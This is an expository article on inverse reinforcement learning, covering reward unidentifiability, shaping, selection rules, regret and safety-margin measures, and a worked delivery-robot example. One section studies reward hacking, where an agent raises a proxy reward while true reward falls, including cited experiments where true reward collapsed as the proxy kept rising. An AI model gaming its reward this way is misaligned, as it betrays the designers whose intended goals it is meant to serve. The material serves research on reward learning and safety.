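# Choosing one reward function when many fit the data: the selection rules and what each implies

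## Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that produces a high total reward. IRL starts with the behaviour of, for example, a driver, a physician or a skilled robot operator, and infers a reward function that would explain it. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces how the two fields arrived at similar mathematics.

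A reward is worth inferring because it still applies when circumstances change. A driver's trade-off between time, distance and safety still applies on a new road network, where the driver's habits from the old one are of little use. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

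Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour equally well, but they can lead to different actions in a new situation. A system that has to act therefore needs a selection rule, a procedure that turns the set of fitting rewards into one reward or one policy. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list common selection rules, including maximum margin and maximum entropy, and point out that none guarantees recovering the true reward. How much the choice of rule matters depends on which reward functions the data fail to rule out.

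### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities T(s′|s,a), a reward function r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. T(s′|s,a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A unit of reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ now.

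A policy π is a rule for which action to take in each state, or with what probability: π(a|s) is the chance of choosing a in s. The return of a policy is the expected total reward it earns, discounted or over a fixed horizon. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted in the same way:

d(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

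return of π under r = Σ d(s,a) · r(s,a), summed over all states and actions

Some texts, such as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026), multiply d by (1 − γ) so that it sums to one, which changes nothing of substance. The second line shows that the return is linear in the occupancy measure and, for a fixed policy, in the reward. A comparison between two policies is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown numbers r(s,a), and most of the geometry of reward selection depends on this.

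### Three models of the demonstrator

A learner needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the demonstrator turns reward into action, to infer reward from behaviour. The feasible set contains every reward that fits the data under that model. The true reward is the unknown reward by which the resulting behaviour should be judged. It lies in the feasible set if the behavioural model is right, but may lie outside it if the model is wrong.

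The simplest model takes the demonstrator to be exactly optimal, so that no other policy earns a higher return. If dE is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, the feasible set consists of all r with

Σ r(s,a) · [dE(s,a) − d(s,a)] ≥ 0 for the occupancy measure d of every policy.

Each condition restricts the rewards to one side of a flat boundary, and the rewards that satisfy every condition form a convex cone with its tip at the zero reward.

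People do not pick the best action every time, and two softer models allow for that. Under maximum causal entropy the demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus, λ times the entropy of the policy in each state along the way. Entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), grows as the policy spreads its choices more evenly, so λ sets how random the behaviour is. The solution is a softmax:

π(a|s) = exp(Qsoft(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Qsoft(s,a′)/λ), summed over all actions a′

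Here Qsoft(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and the value of a state is λ log Σ exp(Qsoft(s,a)/λ), a smooth approximation of the maximum over actions. Economists derive the same formula from a model in which the agent chooses perfectly, but each option carries a random shock that only the agent sees. Kang proves that the two models produce identical data when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution. Fitting the formula to demonstrations is also a way of selecting a reward, but as a model of behaviour the formula only defines which rewards fit.

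Boltzmann rationality uses the same softmax with ordinary action values, where Q(s,a) is the reward for taking a plus the discounted return from acting optimally afterwards. A Boltzmann demonstrator can therefore err at any step but plans as if all its later actions will be optimal, whereas a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator accounts for its own future randomness when it plans.

For all three models, every fitting reward has the same form:

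r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) + g(s,a), summed over next states s′

The function v gives the value of each state, and the data do not constrain it. The term g is the advantage of an action, which is its value minus the value of the state, and its form depends on the model of the demonstrator. For maximum causal entropy, g(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved that in this case each choice of v gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy. For Boltzmann rationality, g(s,a) = λ log(π(a|s) / max_a′ π(a′|s)). For an exactly optimal demonstrator, g is zero on the demonstrated actions and can be any number at or below zero on the others.

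More data of the same sort cannot identify a single reward function, because there are more unknowns than the policy can determine. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. A softmax policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, so n degrees of freedom remain undetermined even for a learner who knows the policy perfectly. An exactly optimal demonstrator leaves more undetermined, since its choices show that the rejected actions were no better but not how much worse they were. A softmax demonstrator gives some information about these differences, because how often it chooses a worse action depends on how much worse that action is.

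Setting v to zero everywhere gives one reward in the family, the logarithm of the demonstrator's own policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that this reward fits the demonstrator's behaviour. Under it, the future is worth nothing in any state, and the immediate payoff already reflects all the demonstrator's foresight. A chess player who gives up a queen to win the game would make the same moves under this reward, but simply because they enjoy giving up queens in such positions.

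### Where the freedom lies

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh begin *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) with a reward that is the same everywhere. If that reward is zero, every policy earns zero, so every policy is optimal, including the one the learner observed. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues argue in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that this example has wrongly led people to think rewards can never be identified. Whether a constant reward fits the data depends on the behavioural model. A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator with a constant reward would choose at random, so a constant reward cannot explain purposeful behaviour under that model. A constant reward is also ruled out if an optimal demonstrator is assumed to take each optimal action some of the time, as in the exact model that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues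 use in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023).

Behaviour also does not determine the scale of the reward. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so an exactly optimal demonstrator behaves identically. In the softmax models, doubling the reward concentrates choices more on the better options, but halving λ has the same effect. An observer who does not know λ cannot tell the two apart, and researchers commonly set λ to 1 and express the reward in those units.

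Potential shaping is a subtler freedom, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Assign to each state a number Φ(s), its potential, with zero for states that end the episode. Then pay the agent for moving to higher potential and charge it for moving to lower:

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path, the added terms cancel in pairs. The agent receives γΦ(s₁) on arriving in a state s₁, and one step later Φ(s₁) is subtracted, discounted by γ. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, the potential of the starting state with its sign reversed, and no policy can influence it. If the reward depends only on state and action, Φ(s′) is replaced by its average over the possible next states, and the added term is exactly a change in the free function v. (Kang and some others write the potential with the opposite sign.) Skalse and colleagues proved that, for such state-action rewards,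 both softmax models determine the reward up to potential shaping and nothing else. A constant shift of all rewards is the special case where Φ is the same in every state.

Finally, many rewards can fit the data because the demonstrator may never visit some states. A softmax demonstrator takes every action with some probability, so it eventually reaches every reachable state, but an exactly optimal one may visit only a few. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in the unvisited states is almost unconstrained. It can take any values that do not make going there worthwhile. For example, if a driver never takes the mountain road, the road could be slightly slow or deadly, and the data would fit either.

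### What is harmless, and until when

Skalse and colleagues propose that the ambiguity in a data source is harmless for a given use if any two rewards that would have produced the same data also give the same result in that use. A change of scale passes this test in every environment, provided the agent simply maximises return. Potential shaping passes if the agent acts in the environment where the data were gathered, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. Not knowing the rewards of unvisited states is harmless for an agent that starts where the demonstrator started and keeps to the demonstrated route. The zero reward fails even in the original environment, because an agent that maximises it may do anything.

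Two rewards that differ only by shaping can favour different behaviour when the deployment environment differs from the one where the data were gathered. Take a hall with two rooms, L and R. In training, the action "left" leads to L and "right" leads to R, and leaving either room ends the episode. The true reward is 1 for going right and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.9. Now shape this reward with a potential of 10 in L and 0 elsewhere. Going left earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 and leaving L earns −10, so a trip through L still totals 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, against 1 for going right. The two rewards therefore rank every policy the same way. Now suppose a wall is moved so that both actions lead to R. Under the true reward, right is still better, by 1 to 0. Under the shaped reward, left is better, by 9 to 1, because the agent still earns the 9 for going left but never enters L and so never receives the −10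 for leaving it.

This problem arises because the shaped reward is stored as a table over states and actions, which builds the training transitions into it. If the reward can also depend on the next state, the agent gets the bonus only when it actually arrives in L, and shaping is safe under any transitions as long as the discount factor stays the same. But such rewards introduce another ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Only the average of the two rewards affects behaviour, so rewards of +x and −x fit the data as well as 0 and 0. If the first state comes up nine times in ten in deployment, the average becomes 0.8x, where x can be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every state and action whose transitions change, the expected learned reward in deployment can be any number. This ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the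 state and action, but the problem of the two rooms remains.

The effect of changing the available options depends on the model of the demonstrator. Van der Laan and colleagues show that with softmax data, the learner can remove options and still correctly predict what the demonstrator would do and how much it would gain or lose, as long as transitions and discounting stay the same. This works because softmax data determine the differences in return between all policies, and every policy that remains was available before. Data from an exactly optimal demonstrator don't support such predictions, because they show only that the chosen option was at least as good as the others, not how the others rank. If the chosen option is removed, the rewards that fit the data may imply different choices.

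Econometricians usually resolve the remaining ambiguity by convention. They treat the reward of one "anchor" action as known in every state, which determines the rest of the reward. In John Rust's study of bus maintenance, for instance, the anchor is the cost of replacing an engine. Kang describes fixing the anchor as a normalisation, not a restriction on preferences. That is right for comparing policies in the training environment, but for predictions under new transitions the anchor is a substantive claim, and if it is false, the predictions can fail as they did in the two rooms.

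### What further environments add

Watching the demonstrator under changed transitions should help identify the reward, because changed transitions expose the differences between fitting rewards. Cao and colleagues worked out when it does. Suppose two softmax demonstrators share one reward but face different transitions or different discount factors. The formula for fitting rewards applies to each, with its own value function, and the two expressions must be equal for every state and action because the reward is the same. With n states, this gives a system of linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values of each state for the two demonstrators. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so at least one degree of freedom always remains. If it is the only one, the two policies determine the reward up to that constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition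 in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails when some non-trivial shaping in one environment changes the reward in the same way as a shaping in the other.

Rolland and colleagues turned the condition into one that a computer can check. The transition matrices of the two environments, stacked in a prescribed way, must form a matrix of rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. In a hundred randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the matrix always had the required rank of 35. The condition also held in a grid of 100 cells when the two demonstrators differed only in how often their moves went astray, and when they differed only in how far ahead they looked.

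In a large class of problems, a second environment is not enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators identifies it if some part of the state evolves by itself, like the weather or a market price. One reason is that a bonus for windy days goes to every policy alike, so it does not affect behaviour. The bonus is harmless for the same reason, as long as the agent cannot control the wind. More generally, they prove that every reward that fits two environments gives an optimal policy in a third if and only if watching a demonstrator in the third would not have narrowed the feasible set any further. In a windy grid of 400 states, four demonstrators under different wind patterns were enough for an agent to act optimally under new patterns, although the reward remained unidentified.

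If the condition fails, at least one reward that fits the data leads to a worse policy in the new environment, so the choice of selection rule matters.

A single environment can sometimes suffice if the demonstrator faces a deadline. Kim and colleagues study softmax demonstrators in deterministic environments, over a fixed number of steps and with a reward function that doesn't change between steps. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the observed frequencies give the totals up to a constant, and the individual rewards have to be worked out from those totals. If every state and action is reachable from every other, this is possible for a long enough horizon exactly when no whole number above one divides the length of every loop. One state where the agent can stay put is enough to meet this condition, because that creates a loop of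 length one. For a maze meant to reveal a mouse's preferences, they therefore advise letting the mouse stay put. If the mouse must instead alternate between black and white squares, adding to the reward of every black square and subtracting a corresponding amount from every white one doesn't affect its behaviour.

This is consistent with the count of unknowns above, because a demonstrator behaves differently with two steps left than with twenty, so the observer in effect sees the same reward at work in several decision problems. Cao and colleagues extended the result to environments with randomness, provided that different action sequences also produce sufficiently varied patterns of state visits.

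All of these theorems assume that the learner knows the softmax policy exactly, and much of the information about the reward comes from the rarest actions. The inferred reward differs by 2.3λ depending on whether a demonstrator takes a bad action once in a thousand times or once in ten thousand, and telling those two rates apart takes many observations. Cao and colleagues warn that errors in the estimated policies can dominate the result when the two environments are nearly alike. Without softmax noise, even well-chosen environments don't determine the scale of the reward. Restricting the reward in advance helps more. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 552 where identification needed 799. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, such as sales and capital stock, they could recover it exactly.

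### The delivery robot

A small example lets us compare selection rules on the same numbers. A robot delivers parcels in a neighbourhood with lawns. Each parcel delivered is worth a and each lawn crossing is worth b, where a and b lie between −1 and 1. The robot's designer may dislike crossings because they wear out the grass, or welcome them because they save time, and the robot does not know which. It makes one decision from the options available.

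| Option | Parcels | Crossings | Worth | Where available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | a | training and deployment |
| B | 0 | 1 | b | training only |
| N (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | training and deployment |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2a + 3b | deployment only |

With a single decision, transitions and discounting play no part. The return of an option is its worth, and the occupancy measure of a policy is the probability it gives to each option. Shaping could only add the same constant to every option's worth, and fixing N at zero rules that out. The restriction to two weights matters because if every option had a separate reward, the training data would not constrain C's reward at all.

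In training the demonstrator picks A. Had the demonstrator been a softmax chooser with known λ, a long record of choices would settle the matter, since a equals λ times the logarithm of how often it chose A relative to N, and b follows from B in the same way. The example assumes exact optimality instead. A is then at least as good as N and at least as good as B, which gives

a ≥ 0 and a ≥ b.

If each reward is written as the pair (a, b), these conditions and the limits of −1 and 1 define a polygon with corners (0, −1), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The last corner is the zero reward. Multiplying any reward in the polygon by a factor between 0 and 1 gives another reward in the polygon, so the conditions do not fix the reward's scale.

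In deployment, C replaces B. N never beats A, because a is not negative in any fitting reward. C beats A when 2a + 3b is greater than a, that is, when b is greater than −a/3. The line b = −a/3 runs through the middle of the polygon. At the corner (1, −1), A earns 1 and C earns −1. At (1, 1), A still earns 1 and C earns 5. C can beat A even when crossings do harm. At (1, −0.2), each crossing does a little harm, but the second parcel makes up for it and C earns 1.4. A designer whose true reward is (1, −1) wants the robot to choose A, and one whose true reward is (1, 1) wants it to choose C, though both would have accepted A in training.

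## How to judge a choice: regret, exploitability and safety margin

If the delivery robot picks C in deployment, a designer whose true reward is (1, −1) loses 2. If it picks A, a designer whose true reward is (1, 1) loses 4. Exploitability and safety margin each summarize such losses as one number per policy, but they can rank the same policies in opposite orders.

### The two measures

Write J(π, r) for the return of policy π under reward r. The regret of π under r is the amount by which π falls short of the best policy for r:

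Regret(π, r) = [max over all policies π′ of J(π′, r)] − J(π, r)

Regret is zero when π is optimal for r and positive otherwise. Any reward in the feasible set F could be the true one, and exploitability is the regret in the worst case:

Exploitability(π) = max over r in F of Regret(π, r)

A selected reward is as exploitable as the policy that is optimal for it. If several policies are optimal, the cautious approach is to judge the reward by the most exploitable one. This matters for the zero reward, which makes every policy optimal, including the most exploitable.

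Safety margin replaces the best policy with the demonstrated behaviour, πE:

Safety margin(π) = min over r in F of [J(π, r) − J(πE, r)]

The safety margin compares the policy's return in deployment with the return the demonstrated behaviour would earn there, so that behaviour must still be possible in deployment. A policy with a margin of zero or more does at least as well as the demonstrated behaviour, whichever of the fitting rewards is the true one. A margin of −3 means the policy could earn as much as 3 less than the demonstrated behaviour.

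### Why checking the corners is enough

The robot's feasible set contains infinitely many rewards, but four of them are enough to determine both measures. Returns are linear in the reward, so under the reward halfway between two others, r₁ and r₂, a policy earns the average of what it earns under each. It can't earn more under either reward than the best policy for that reward, so the best return at the midpoint is at most the average of the best returns for r₁ and r₂. The same argument works for any other weighting, so the best return is a convex function of the reward. Regret is the best return minus J(π, r), which is linear in r, so regret is convex too.

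On the line between two rewards, regret never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. Every point of a polygon is a weighted average of the corners, so the largest regret occurs at a corner. The safety margin is the minimum of a linear function, which also occurs at a corner.

This argument depends on the limits of −1 and 1. Without them, the reward could be made arbitrarily large, and the exploitability of A, N and C would be infinite.

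### The robot's three options

| | (0, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Return of N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return of C | −3 | −1 | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| Regret of A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Regret of N | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Regret of C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A's return minus A's | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N's return minus A's | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
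| C's return minus A's | −3 | −2 | 4 | 0 | −3 |

The last column gives exploitabilities of 3 for C, 4 for A and 5 for N, and safety margins of 0 for A, −1 for N and −3 for C. C is the best option by exploitability, followed by A, but A is the best by safety margin and C is the worst.

They differ because a missed gain counts as a loss under regret. If the true reward is (1, 1), a robot that sticks to A forgoes 4, which is more than it can lose by choosing C. The safety margin leaves out that missed gain, because A only repeats what the demonstrator did. A driver who keeps to the old route after a new bridge opens has a safety margin of zero, however many hours the bridge would save. Safety margin therefore suits cases where the existing behaviour is acceptable and damage is hard to undo. Exploitability is more suitable when carrying on as before could be a serious mistake.

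If the demonstrator is exactly optimal, exploitability and safety margin always rank options the same way in the training environment. The demonstrated behaviour is then the best policy under every fitting reward, so regret is the shortfall against it. For example, option B has an exploitability of 2 and a safety margin of −2 there. The rankings can differ only when deployment offers something that may be better than the demonstrated behaviour.

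### How reward hacking differs

Reward hacking is a related failure, in which an agent scores higher on the reward it has while doing worse on the reward its designer cares about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Two rewards r₁ and r₂ are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

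J(π, r₁) < J(π′, r₁) and J(π, r₂) > J(π′, r₂).

If r₁ is the selected reward and r₂ the true one, moving from policy π to π′ increases the expected selected reward but decreases the expected true reward. In one published example, a robot cleans a house with three equally valuable rooms. A reward that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable by this definition, as long as the robot makes no random choices. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms, which is worth more.

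Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every pair of rewards is hackable once randomised policies are allowed. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one reward gives every policy the same return. In the delivery robot example, the rewards (1, −0.2) and (1, 1) both rank C above A and A above N. A earns 1 under both rewards, but a coin toss between C and N is worth 0.7 under the first and 2.5 under the second. The two rewards therefore rank the coin toss and A in opposite orders, which makes the pair hackable, although a robot that maximises either reward chooses C and loses nothing if the other is true.

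Hackability concerns the order of policies, whereas exploitability concerns the size of the loss once the agent has found the best policy for its reward. Hackability is the stricter test, which is useful because training often stops short of the optimum and can change behaviour abruptly on the way. In experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, the true reward first rose with the proxy, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable pair need not lead to actual hacking. The test is little help in choosing among rewards that fit the data, since nearly all pairs that disagree about anything fail it.

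*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to the safety margin. A policy optimised for a proxy is hacking if it earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. If the base policy is the demonstrated behaviour, a policy with a safety margin of zero or more can't be hacking, whichever fitting reward is the true one. C can be, because it earns less than A when the true reward is (1, −1).

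### Decisions under ignorance

Statisticians and economists have long studied choices of this form under the name of decision under ignorance. A decision-maker has a table with an option in each row, a possible state of the world in each column and a payoff in each cell, but no probabilities for the states. In reward selection, each fitting reward plays the part of a state. Three classical criteria apply directly:

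- Wald's maximin criterion, from 1950, chooses the option with the highest worst payoff.
- Savage's minimax regret criterion, from 1951, chooses the option with the smallest worst regret. Sinn (1980) also credits Niehans, who proposed it in 1948.
- Laplace's rule, from the eighteenth century, gives every state equal weight and chooses the option with the highest average payoff.

In the robot's table, A and N tie at 0 under maximin. C is the choice under minimax regret if the robot is not allowed to randomise. With equal weights on the four corners, A has the highest average at 0.5, compared with 0.25 for C and 0 for N.

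The mathematician John Milnor approached the disagreement by listing conditions that a reasonable criterion might meet. His study, *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), appeared in its best-known version in 1954. Six of the conditions are enough to produce a conflict:

- Ordering: the criterion ranks all options consistently.
- Symmetry: the labels of options and states make no difference.
- Strong domination: an option that pays more in every state ranks higher.
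- Row adjunction: adding an option doesn't change how the existing ones rank.
- Column linearity: adding the same amount to every payoff in one column changes nothing.
- Column duplication: listing a state twice changes nothing.

Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979) restates Milnor's theorem that Laplace's rule is the only criterion that meets the first five conditions. Laplace's rule fails the sixth, column duplication, so no criterion meets all six.

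Wald's maximin criterion violates column linearity, so adding a constant to every entry in a column can change its choice. This is a serious fault for reward selection because behaviour does not reveal the zero point. In the robot's table, subtracting the best return in each column from every entry in that column gives the regrets with a minus sign, and maximin picks C. Subtracting A's return instead gives the differences used to calculate the safety margin, and maximin picks only A. Exploitability and safety margin are therefore the same worst-case calculation with different zero points. A worst-case return is meaningful only if the designer has a reason for the chosen zero, such as a real state of affairs in which the robot does nothing.

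Another weakness of maximin is that it ranks A and N equally because their worst cases are equal, even though A is at least as good as N under every fitting reward and often better. *Characterizing cautious choice* (Mosquera, Borm and colleagues, 2008) defends such ties by arguing that cautious choice aims to avoid disaster, and options with the same worst case are equally good at that.

Savage's criterion breaks row adjunction, so a new ability can change a robot's choice among its old options. Suppose the robot gains an option M, mending the lawn, which undoes two crossings and is worth −2b. If the true reward is (0, −1), M earns 2, and the regret of C rises from 3 to 5. The exploitability of A remains 4, and that of M is 7. The robot now prefers A to C because of an option that it will not take. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag,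 2006) shows that a new option can change the ranking of the others only if it is the sole best option in some state, as M is. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) treats such reversals as the sign that a decision-maker perceives ambiguity.

Laplace's rule is sensitive to how the states are listed. If the corner (1, 1) appears twice, the average of C rises to 1.2 and that of A only to 0.6, so the choice switches from A to C. The economist Ken Binmore regards this as fatal, because someone who is completely ignorant has no reason to treat a duplicate as a separate, equally likely state. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, replies that every plausible criterion has the same problem. In the proof, one option yields 2 and 1 in two states and another yields 1 and 2, so by symmetry they are equally good. Splitting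 the second state in two turns them into (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), which are still equally good if splitting makes no difference. A third option, (2, 2, 1), rearranges (1, 2, 2), so those two are equally good as well. So (2, 1, 1) is as good as (2, 2, 1), even though (2, 2, 1) is better in one state and never worse. Maximin and minimax regret avoid the contradiction only by giving up some other condition in the proof. For example, both can fail to favour an option that is never worse and sometimes better.

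All three criteria also need a common unit, because each column here is a different reward function, whereas the columns of an ordinary decision table all hold one person's utilities. Puppe and Schlag find that justifying even minimax regret, which compares payoffs only within a column, requires payoffs to be comparable across columns. In the example, the limits of −1 and 1 supply the unit. If a crossing could be worth as little as −2, C's exploitability would rise to 6 while A's stayed at 4, and minimax regret would pick A.

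### From criteria to selection rules

| Classical criterion | Selection rule | Choice in the example | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's maximin | Worst-case value | A or N | Column linearity |
| Savage's minimax regret | Minimax regret | C | Row adjunction |
| Laplace's equal weighting | Average reward | A | Column duplication |

Returns are linear in the reward, so a policy's average return over the feasible set equals its return under the average reward. The policy that is best for the average reward is therefore also the one Laplace's rule picks.

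Maximum margin and maximum entropy came from machine learning and have no direct counterpart among the classical criteria. They select a reward by how it accounts for the demonstrations, without comparing how much each option would lose if another fitting reward were true. Unlike the safety margin, the margin in "maximum margin" is the amount by which the demonstrated behaviour outscores the alternatives in training, under one selected reward.

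The rules also differ in what they return. Worst-case value and minimax regret return a policy, so the designer has to run them again, with the whole feasible set, for every new environment. Maximum margin, maximum entropy, the average and the smallest-error centre return a reward, which an agent can optimise in any environment. But a single reward leaves out the uncertainty. A robot given only the reward (1, 1) would value C at 5, with no information that the true value might be −3.

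Exploitability measures only the behaviour that a selected reward produces. The rewards (1, 1) and (1, −0.2) both lead to C, so both have an exploitability of 3, although they differ on whether crossings do harm. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that such a difference need not matter for imitating a demonstrator but is crucial for learning what the demonstrator wants. The second aim requires measuring the error in the reward itself, which Lazzati and Metelli's framework does.

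## The maximum-margin reward

Maximum margin was one of the first selection rules in IRL. Of the rewards that fit the data, it picks the one under which the demonstrated behaviour beats its alternatives by the most. In the delivery robot's training data, the reward (1, 0.9) puts A 0.1 ahead of the next-best option, B. Under (1, −1), the next-best option is N, and A leads it by 1, so the rule ranks (1, −1) higher. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the idea in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as a "natural heuristic" for avoiding rewards, such as zero, that make every policy optimal.

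### Ng and Russell's linear programme

Ng and Russell first attach rewards to states, so the reward R is a list of n numbers. Relabel the actions so that the demonstrator's choice in every state is called action 1. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action 1, and Pₐ the matrix for another action a. If v lists the value of following the demonstrator from each state, then v = R + γP₁v, which gives v = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. All actions in a state collect the same immediate reward and differ only in where they lead. The demonstrator is therefore optimal exactly when action 1 leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action does:

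(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state, for every other action a

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the condition in these steps. It describes the feasible set for an exactly optimal demonstrator whose reward depends only on the state. To choose within that set, Ng and Russell take the smallest value of the left-hand side in each state, which is the gap between the demonstrated action and the next best one. They then solve a linear programme:

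maximise (sum of the gaps over all states) − c · (sum of |R(s)| over all states)

subject to the condition above and −Rmax ≤ R(s) ≤ Rmax

Without the limit Rmax, doubling the reward would double every gap, and the programme would have no solution. The second term is an L1 penalty, which pushes the reward in many states to exactly zero and so favours simple explanations. A larger c leaves fewer states with a nonzero reward, and beyond a critical value only the zero reward remains. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for that value and suggest setting c just below it to get the simplest nonzero reward.

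The delivery robot makes one decision, so there is one gap, the smaller of a and a − b. With a and b limited to between −1 and 1, the largest possible gap is 1, and every reward with a = 1 and b between −1 and 0 reaches it. Under these tied rewards, A is worth 1 in deployment and C is worth 2 + 3b, so the robot picks C if b is above −1/3 and A if b is below. Without a penalty, the robot's behaviour depends on which tied reward the software returns. A penalty with c between 0 and 1 breaks the tie in favour of (1, 0), and any c above 1 gives the zero reward. Under (1, 0), the lawn has no value either way, so C is worth 2, A is worth 1, and the robot picks C.

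Often the learner has only recorded trajectories, not the demonstrator's full policy. For this case, Ng and Russell write the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as parcels and crossings, with a limit on each weight. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes the procedure step by step. The learner starts with a list containing one random policy and estimates that policy's return and the demonstrator's. It chooses the weights that maximise the difference between the demonstrator's return and each listed policy's return, summed over the list. It then finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats the process.

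Summing the gaps changes the robot's choice. With N and B on the list, the sum is a + (a − b) = 2a − b, which is largest at (1, −1). C is worth −1 under that reward, so the robot picks A. Once N is the nearest rival, making crossings more harmful no longer increases the smallest gap, but it still increases the sum by widening the gap to B. Maximizing the sum therefore makes crossings as harmful as the limits allow.

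The sum also depends on how many alternatives the learner lists. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, teaches a version that adds up the gaps to all other actions and subtracts the L1 penalty. With c = 1.5, this version gives the robot (1, 0), and the robot picks C. If the learner lists B twice, the same version gives (1, −1), and the robot picks A. Laplace's rule has the same weakness when someone lists a state twice.

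Ng and Russell tested their algorithms on small problems. In one, an agent crosses a 5-by-5 grid in which 30 per cent of moves go in a random direction. In another, an underpowered car must climb out of a valley. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a reimplementation by the programmer Shaz-5, recovered a reward close to the true one in the grid. Zhu and colleagues used a 16-by-16 grid with five actions and 10 per cent random moves. The cosine similarity between the recovered reward and the true one was 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and a random reward would score about 0. The best policy for the recovered reward matched the true optimal policy in 94 per cent of states. Since the constraints keep the demonstrated policy optimal, the other 6 per cent are presumably ties, where another action is as good as the demonstrated one.

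### Abbeel and Ng: matching the demonstrator's features

Four years later, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used the margin for the more modest purpose of finding a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator, without trying to find the demonstrator's reward.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, with weights w. The return of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature. If the learner's totals lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's totals μE, their returns differ by at most ε for every w of length 1 or less, so the learner doesn't need to know the true w.

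Their algorithm finds such a policy in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. Stop if t is at most ε.
4. Otherwise find the best policy for w, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the same quadratic programme that a support vector machine solves to separate two groups of points. When the loop stops, there are no weights for which the demonstrator outscores every collected policy by more than ε. Some random mixture of the collected policies then comes within ε of the demonstrator's totals, and a second quadratic programme finds it. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds before the loop stops grows only slightly faster than k. The number of demonstrations their proof requires also depends on k, not on the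 number of states.

They state that the algorithm need not recover the true reward. Suppose the loop starts from policy N in the robot's training environment. The first weights are (1, 0), the best policy for them is A, and the loop stops. If the loop starts from B instead, the first weights are (0.71, −0.71), and it again stops with A as the best policy. The guarantee holds in both runs. But a designer who uses the weights in deployment gets C from the first run and A from the second, because the learner picked a different starting policy at random.

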